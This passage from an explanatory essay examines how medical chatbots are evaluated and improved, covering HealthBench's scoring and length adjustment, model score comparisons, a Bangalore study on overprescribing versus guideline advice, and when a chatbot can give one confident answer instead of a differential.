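OpenAI tests these behaviours with HealthBench, the collection of health conversations that Handler and colleagues drew on to study premature closure. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI worked with 262 physicians in 60 countries to develop the 5,000 conversations. *Medmarks* (2026) reports 48,562 different marking criteria, about ten per conversation, and notes that models generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed.

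Each criterion is worth a set number of points, with negative points for harmful behaviour. Another model checks the answer against each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. For the headache, physicians might give 10 points for saying when to go to an emergency department, 7 for asking how fast the pain came on, 5 for mentioning a possible bleed and 3 for making clear that migraine is not certain. They might deduct 8 for a firm diagnosis without any check for danger signs. On this invented scale, the single-diagnosis reply scores −8 out of 25, the hedged reply 3 and the ranked reply 25.

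Two of HealthBench's seven conversation themes bear directly on differentials. Context-seeking tests whether a model notices that key information is missing and asks for the most informative part of it. Responding under uncertainty tests whether it hedges appropriately when the facts or the medical evidence are incomplete. OpenAI also reports scores on two subsets. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 difficult conversations. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and uses only 34 criteria, which several physicians validated and which cover critical behaviour such as emergency referrals.

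OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives these length-adjusted scores out of 100 for two models that now have successors and the model they replaced in ChatGPT.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 51.4 | 53.3 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.7 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 38.4 | 44.1 | 54.0 |

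The models do well on the behaviour that physicians agree is critical and much worse on everything else a good answer should contain. These are overall scores, though, so a model could improve by writing clearer explanations without asking more questions. An average also hides unreliable answers, which matters because a patient sees only one reply. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that on the original tests, worst-case performance was a third lower, and that models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and seeking context.

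*HealthBench Professional* covers clinicians' questions to ChatGPT about patient care, documentation and medical research. Three or more physicians wrote and revised the criteria for each conversation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the examples come from doctors trying to expose weaknesses, and OpenAI deliberately included more of the hardest ones. In April 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians and 48.1 outside it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 and Grok 4.2 36.1. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7.

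OpenAI designed this test, ran it and used GPT-5.4 to mark the answers, including GPT-5.4's own. However, it picked conversations that were difficult for its own models, which should have helped its rivals. The comparison with physicians is weak evidence about ordinary practice because doctors rarely write chat-style answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI noted this limitation in the original HealthBench. The users are clinicians, so a high score is no evidence that a patient would understand the answer.

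### Length, caution and what people accept

Long answers can earn more points by covering more criteria. A reply that listed fifteen causes of headache could match the ranked reply's 25 points and leave the patient no better informed. OpenAI therefore deducts 2.99 points on HealthBench for every 500 characters above 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 Instant before the adjustment and 3.6 points higher after it, so two-thirds of the gain came from shorter answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 1,514 characters. The ranked reply has about 700, and even that may be too much for someone with a terrible headache, which is a good reason to put the emergency instruction in the second sentence.

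A shorter answer is not always clearer, and a character count does not show whether a model cut a digression or the danger signs. The length adjustment corrects a flaw in the scoring, but only a test with readers could show whether they understand shorter answers better.

In the earlier table, sending everyone to hospital catches five more haemorrhages than the ranked reply but requires 860 more visits, or 172 for each extra haemorrhage. At a 3% test threshold, about 33 investigations per case found are acceptable, so the extra visits are not worthwhile by that standard. A company that fears one missed haemorrhage more than 172 wasted trips might still prefer to send everyone, because others bear the burden of those trips.

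People do not always want the most accurate advice. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, studied this in Bangalore, where patients are used to doctors who overprescribe. They showed 100 adults on a large institutional campus pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. Both chatbots asked similar questions and reached the same correct diagnosis. One followed medical guidelines, recommending rest and fluids for the cold, for example, while the other prescribed what local doctors often do, such as antibiotics.

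Fifty-four percent of participants preferred the overprescribing chatbot in at least two of the three comparisons. This result could easily be due to chance, although the researchers describe it as a majority rejecting guideline advice. The difference by education was much clearer, with 72% of people who had not studied beyond grade 12 preferring the overprescribing chatbot, compared with 36% of those with a degree. Some participants saw advice to rest as no treatment. One found the guideline chatbot less believable because it gave the patient more options than "a typical Indian doctor" would.

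The researchers then showed another 100 people the overprescribing chatbot alongside one that added a short explanation to its guideline advice. For the cold, the second chatbot explained that antibiotics treat bacterial infections. This time, 85% preferred the guideline advice, and the shift occurred in both education groups.

That is a large effect for a sentence or two, but the design probably exaggerates it. Participants saw the conversations side by side, so they read the reasons against a treatment right next to the conversation that recommended it. A real user sees one chatbot and may trust a doctor who prescribes the opposite. Raghunath and colleagues also tested treatment advice, not lists of diagnoses. Still, the result supports telling the headache patient why they need a scan, especially if they expected to hear "migraine". The comments also suggest a risk in offering several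 diagnoses to people who associate competence with a short, firm answer. Starting with a firm instruction may reduce that risk, though nobody has tested it.

### Prompts, training and interfaces

A developer can already ask for the five-part answer in a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. This takes little work, but the results so far are modest. Handler and colleagues' safety prompt reduced premature closure on health questions only slightly, although it never told models to ask questions. In the study by Zuo and colleagues, an instruction to consider all relevant medical aspects recovered some of the accuracy that models lost when patients were biased. The Lahore trial should show how much a more specific prompt helps real users.

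Training can change a chatbot's behaviour for everyone, including people who will never see a prompt. OpenAI says its physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses and that their feedback becomes marking criteria. The company asked a panel of physicians to compare 3,500 responses, some from several models and some written by other physicians. The panel found that, compared with older models and the physicians, GPT-5.5 Instant less often failed to ask for needed context and missed fewer red flags.

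This is the most direct evidence that models have become better at asking, but it comes from the company that sells them. OpenAI attributes the progress to both more capable models and the physicians' work, so the evidence does not show what rewarding clarification achieves by itself. However, the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave correct answers lower scores when they were hedged, so a company that used one in training would undo part of what its physicians taught the chatbot.

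An interface can fix the format so that the questions always come first and the disposition has its own place on the screen. Structured interviews made the chatbot for Fitbit users more accurate, and the German symptom app improved people's decisions, though neither study isolates the effect of the format. A fixed format also suits some questions badly, since a patient who wants to understand a scan report does not need a triage interview.

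The evidence for improving people's decisions is strongest for interfaces, while training reaches the most people. A company could combine them by having an ordinary chatbot switch to a structured interview when a user describes new symptoms, then return to free conversation once it has advised them on what care to seek and how soon. The company would have to measure how often the chatbot fails to switch, since a patient who mentions a sudden headache while asking about work stress might never get the interview.

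### When one confident answer is right

Not every question about symptoms needs a differential. Suppose a plain right answer is better for the reader than a hedged right answer by an amount *g*, and a plain wrong answer is worse than a hedged wrong one by an amount *l*. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the chatbot should leave out the hedge when:

*p × g > (1 − p) × l, which means p > l ÷ (g + l)*

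The threshold for giving one confident answer has the same form as the threshold for treating a patient without a test. If a confident mistake does four times as much harm as a correct, plain answer does good, the chatbot needs to be more than 80% sure. If it does 99 times as much harm, the chatbot needs to be more than 99% sure. An 80% probability of migraine is well below that stricter threshold, but a bull's-eye rash after a tick bite might make Lyme disease likely enough to meet it.

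The rule applies to instructions as well as diagnoses. When a patient has a 32% chance of a haemorrhage, the chatbot cannot be confident of any diagnosis, but it can be confident that the patient should go to hospital, and it should say so without hedges such as "you may want to".

A single answer is also enough when the alternatives would all lead to the same care. The man with a cold in the Bangalore study had a cough, a runny nose, a mild fever and slight muscle aches. Dozens of viruses could have caused these symptoms, and listing a few would not have helped him. He needed to know that he had a cold, why antibiotics would not cure it, and which symptoms would mean he should see a doctor.
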